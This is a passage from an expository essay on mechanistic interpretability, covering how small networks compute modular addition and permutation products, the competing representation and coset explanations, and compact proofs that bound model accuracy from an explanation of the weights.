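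If the formula were exact, replacing the logits with it would not change the loss. Since the loss fell, the network must compute the formula plus something that makes its answers slightly worse. The extra 5 per cent is part of what the network computes, even if an engineer could call it noise.

As with the earlier correlation of 0.99, a significance test would add little, because the researchers can calculate every logit for every pair of inputs. The only uncertainty is what the remaining 5 per cent means.

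The account also only partly explains where the products of sines and cosines come from. Two of the four attention heads compute them approximately, for frequencies 35 and 52. The products for the other three frequencies presumably come from the MLP neurons, which apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs with products of sines and cosines, but did not derive these products from the ReLU. In four more training runs, they found the same algorithm with three or four frequencies, which differed from run to run.

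Other networks do modular addition differently. Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), called this algorithm the Clock and described a second one, the Pizza. The Pizza averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint is closer to the centre when a and b are far apart, so the score becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the same for every c, so it doesn't change which answer scores highest. The two algorithms therefore give the same answers, but a researcher could tell them apart by checking whether the network's confidence depends on a − b. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the training settings can determine which mechanism a network learns. Earlier studies had found that simple one-layer networks without attention use about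 half as many frequencies as the modulus, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113, while one-layer transformers use far fewer.

### Two explanations of one network

Modular addition forms a group, which is a set of elements with a suitable rule for combining any two of them into a third. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects, called permutations, also form a group. Combining two permutations means doing one after the other, and the order matters.

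Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to combine permutations. They proposed that the networks use representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations, which means ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

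trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹),

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. If c = ab, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the earlier algorithm is a special case.

They had strong evidence for this account. In their main network, two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. One was the "standard" representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices, and the other was the "sign", which records whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. Keeping only these two representations in the logits reduced the test loss by 70 per cent. Nearly all the variance in the input embeddings was in the 17 dimensions, out of 120, that the two representations need. When they removed the standard representation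 of the product ab from the hidden layer, the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, also worse than guessing. They found similar results in two architectures and seven groups.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup for permutations of five and six objects and proposed instead that the network sorts permutations into sets called cosets. One coset, for example, contains all 24 permutations of five objects that send object 1 to place 5. A neuron that tests for this coset receives one of five values (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4) from each of the two permutations being combined. The two values cancel exactly when the combined permutation sends object 1 to place 5, so any other total rules out every answer in the coset. Because ReLU turns negative totals into zero, the network also needs neurons with the signs reversed. With tests for all 25 combinations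 of object and place, it can eliminate every wrong answer.

The researchers trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. For each neuron, they added up the variance within the cosets of a subgroup and divided it by the neuron's total variance. For over 99.2 per cent of neurons, this ratio was below 1 for at least one subgroup, and for most of those neurons it was below 10⁻⁶. They searched 156 subgroups for each neuron in the five-object networks and 1,455 in the six-object ones, but searching that many is very unlikely to produce such small ratios by chance. Removing the neurons that did not fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks and lowered it to 98 or 99 per cent in the other two.

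They also made changes whose effects the coset account predicts:

| Change to the five-object networks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs to each neuron | 100% |
| Reverse the sign of one input only | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100%, with a lower loss |

### Why more evidence did not decide between them

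The two accounts predict nearly the same logits. In the standard representation, a permutation's trace is one less than the number of objects it leaves in place. The permutation abc⁻¹ leaves as many objects in place as ab and c send to the same place. So if a network counts the tests on which ab and c agree, as the coset account suggests, its scores will exceed the traces by 1. For example, if c agrees with ab on three of the five objects, it will score 3 by counting and 2 by the trace, while the right answer will score 5 by counting and 4 by the trace. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change a network's probabilities.

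A perfect correlation with the traces would therefore support both accounts equally, regardless of its statistical significance. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this link between coset counts and traces and concluded that most of the evidence for the representation account also fits their own.

Their own evidence was not decisive either. They found no sign that the hidden layer multiplied matrices, except for the 1 × 1 matrices of the sign representation, and argued that the representation account does not predict the improvement with the absolute value. But Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how ReLU multiplies the matrices, so their account makes no clear prediction about replacing it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on a network that they knew did not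 fit the coset account, and got results in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was only weak evidence for it. (This is the dispute behind Lan and colleagues' auditing proposal.)

### An account that explains both observations

Wu and colleagues noticed that the matrices in these networks act on a small set of vectors and only rearrange them. A regular tetrahedron shows how this works for four objects, because each of its 24 symmetries moves corners to corners. For five objects, the standard representation rearranges five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Call two vectors in the set u and v, and let r be a fixed vector that the network learns. The proposed score for answer c is

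−Σ (u · ρ(c)v) × ReLU(u · ρ(a)r − r · ρ(b)v),

where the sum covers every pair u and v, including pairs in which they are the same vector. Each of the 25 pairs needs a neuron.

This formula explains both groups' observations. The term u · ρ(a)r is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(a), which is why Chughtai and colleagues found representations. The term also takes only five values, because applying the inverse of a to u gives one of the five vectors. This is why Stander and colleagues found neurons that are constant on cosets.

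It is possible to prove that the formula works for five evenly spaced vectors of length 1. Relabelling the vectors turns the score into

−Σ (u · ρ(g)v) × ReLU(r · (u − v)),

where g = a⁻¹cb⁻¹. If c is right, g leaves everything in place. The pairs with u = v then contribute nothing, because ReLU(0) is 0. For all other pairs, u · v is −1/4, so their contributions are zero or positive. If c is wrong, g moves some vectors onto others, and for those pairs −1/4 becomes 1. As long as r has a different dot product with each vector, at least one of these pairs has a positive ReLU term, so the total is lower.

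The account also explains a puzzling finding from the earlier work, that networks learn the standard representation much more often than its "sign-standard" variant even though both use 4 × 4 matrices. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the variant, so the variant needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

The proof covers the ideal formula, but trained weights only approximate it. Wu and colleagues therefore needed a way to show that a real network is close enough to the ideal one.

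### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

The method they used comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right on an average of 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

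The explanation is simple. The single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies the numbers it attends to. The researchers turned this into a proof in four steps:

1. They divided the network's calculation into parts that matter according to the explanation (attention based on size, and copying) and parts that should barely matter (each number's position, and a direct path from the last number to the output).
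2. Where they did not calculate a part exactly, they assumed that it had the most harmful effect its weights allow.
3. They found a small set of sequences that settles all the others. These contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one more. If the network is right on all such sequences built from a longer list's numbers, with the same largest and last number, it is right on that list too.
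4. They counted the sequences for which the right answer must still win. The share of these is a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy.

The bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong, because the proof checks the actual weights. A poor explanation only makes the bound lower or the proof longer. Gross and colleagues tried 102 versions of the proof, including these:

| Method | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
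|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Divide the network into parts and check the small set | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention grows with size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Dividing the network into parts reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next reduction in computation, by a factor of about 16, lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. The proofs in the last two rows use the same explanation of the same networks, so a low bound may result from a weak proof rather than a bad explanation.

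Much of the loss comes from small weights that the explanation leaves out. Suppose that 10,000 unexplained terms each change a score by 0.01, up or down. If their signs are random, the total change is typically about 1. In the worst case, all the signs agree and the total is 100. If the right answer leads by 10, the network will almost always be right, but a proof that has to allow for the worst case can't guarantee it.

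Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention weights. The pattern in which attention grows with size was about 620 times as strong as the next-largest pattern. But when they simplified each matrix behind it separately and assumed that the errors combined as badly as possible, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

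Random testing would give a better figure for accuracy alone. A network that is right 99.92 per cent of the time would make about eight mistakes on 10,000 random sequences, which gives a 95 per cent lower limit of about 99.86 per cent. But this limit has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and it would be the same for a network nobody understood. The compact proof's bound also measures how much of the network's behaviour the explanation accounts for. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they reward explanations that are both accurate and simple.

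### Proofs for the permutation networks

Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. For each network, a program used the explanation to build an ideal version that follows the formula exactly. The program calculated the margin between the correct answer's logit and the next highest in the ideal version. This took only one run because the formula treats all pairs of inputs alike. The program then calculated an upper bound on the difference between the real and ideal logits. Wherever the margin exceeds this bound, the real network's answer must be correct.

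| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 14,400 pairs | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Use the coset account | 0% | Not reported |
| Use the unified account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average for the unified account is misleading, because the bound was usually close to 100 per cent or zero. It was at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks. The standard error is about five percentage points, so the explanation probably gives a strong guarantee for between 35 and 55 per cent of networks trained this way.

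Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of the networks departed from the formula. In some, r varied between neurons when it should have been constant. Others lacked neurons for some of the pairs. Excluding networks with either fault raises the average bound to 91.7 per cent. This figure is less informative than the 45 per cent, because Wu and colleagues identified the faults by investigating why the proof had failed.

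All the networks they examined, including the ones they could not explain, had the properties the two earlier groups had reported. Their neurons matched representations and were nearly constant on cosets. A researcher who tested only for these properties would have concluded that she understood every network.

The coset account could still be true even though its bound is zero. It leaves a lot unspecified, including what values a neuron takes when its inputs do not cancel, so the proof had to assume the worst about them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary, and that translating an informal explanation into a proof requires judgement. They could not get a useful bound from the representation account alone either. A low bound is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, even though a high one is strong evidence for it.

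### Exact answers from an approximate formula

The simplest way to prove that a network always gives the right answer on a small domain is to check every input. For addition modulo 113, a computer can run all 12,769 pairs in moments. If every answer is right, the proof is complete and needs no p-value or confidence interval. But a network that had memorised the answers would also pass, so the check provides no evidence about the mechanism.

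An exact internal formula is a separate claim, and it can be false of a network that never makes a mistake. At frequency 35, the identity for cos(w(a + b)) needs equal weights on its two products. Nanda and colleagues measured weights of 40.7 and 43.6. The network therefore computes approximately

40.7 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb) = 42.15 cos(w(a + b)) − 1.45 cos(w(a − b)).

The last term depends on the difference between the inputs, which is irrelevant to their sum. This term is far larger than rounding error, so the exact formula is false for this network. But the network's answer depends only on which logit is largest, and an error this small does not necessarily change that.

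The proofs for the permutation networks show how to make a precise claim about an approximate formula, by bounding how far the real logits can be from the ideal ones on any pair of inputs. An equivalence test can support a similar claim at a chosen confidence level, but the proofs make the bound certain except for rounding error, which Wu and colleagues left out of their formal treatment.

The network's structure may explain some of the remaining error. According to Wu and colleagues, Yip and colleagues (2024) found that the ReLU neurons in modular arithmetic networks can be understood as numerically estimating an integral. They used this to bound the network's error in far less time than checking every pair of inputs. Since a network has a limited number of neurons, the estimate will usually be close but not exact.

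Some theorems do give exact formulas for idealised networks. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Morwani and colleagues for networks with one hidden layer that square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. It shows that the network that separates right answers from wrong ones by the widest margin must have the features that Chughtai and colleagues found. Like the theorems about gradient descent in attention layers, this result describes the best possible network, which training may only approach. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses theory and experiments to study how training produces these features in a two-layer network. It attributes them to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random initial weights give some features a head start.

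### The obstacles in large language models

Exhaustive checking works for a large language model if the domain is narrow enough. With 100 names and one sentence template, the task with Mary and John has 9,900 ordered pairs of different names, fewer than the pairs in addition modulo 113. A researcher could run them all and report exactly how often the model picks the right name, but the result would apply only to those sentences. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, too many to check.

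A compact proof could in principle cover a large domain, but the researcher would first have to define the right output for every input. That is easy when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but hard for ordinary text. She could instead try to prove something narrower, such as that the model never gives the repeated name a higher probability than the right one in a certain kind of sentence. Even that would require a much more complete explanation than researchers have now. The circuit for the name task accounts for most of the right name's lead over the repeated name on average, but a proof would have to bound the effect of everything outside the circuit for every sentence of that kind.

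The networks in these proofs are also much simpler than language models. The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied had one layer with one attention head, and no MLP or LayerNorm. The permutation networks had a single hidden layer and no attention. The 2026 study of modular addition is about two-layer networks. In a language model with dozens of layers, the worst-case errors from each layer would feed into the next, and the bound would probably become useless long before the output.

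Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about what typically happens. This could give much tighter bounds, because small errors usually partly cancel. But the result would no longer be a proof, since it would depend on an assumption about how the unexplained errors are related, and researchers would have to test that assumption.
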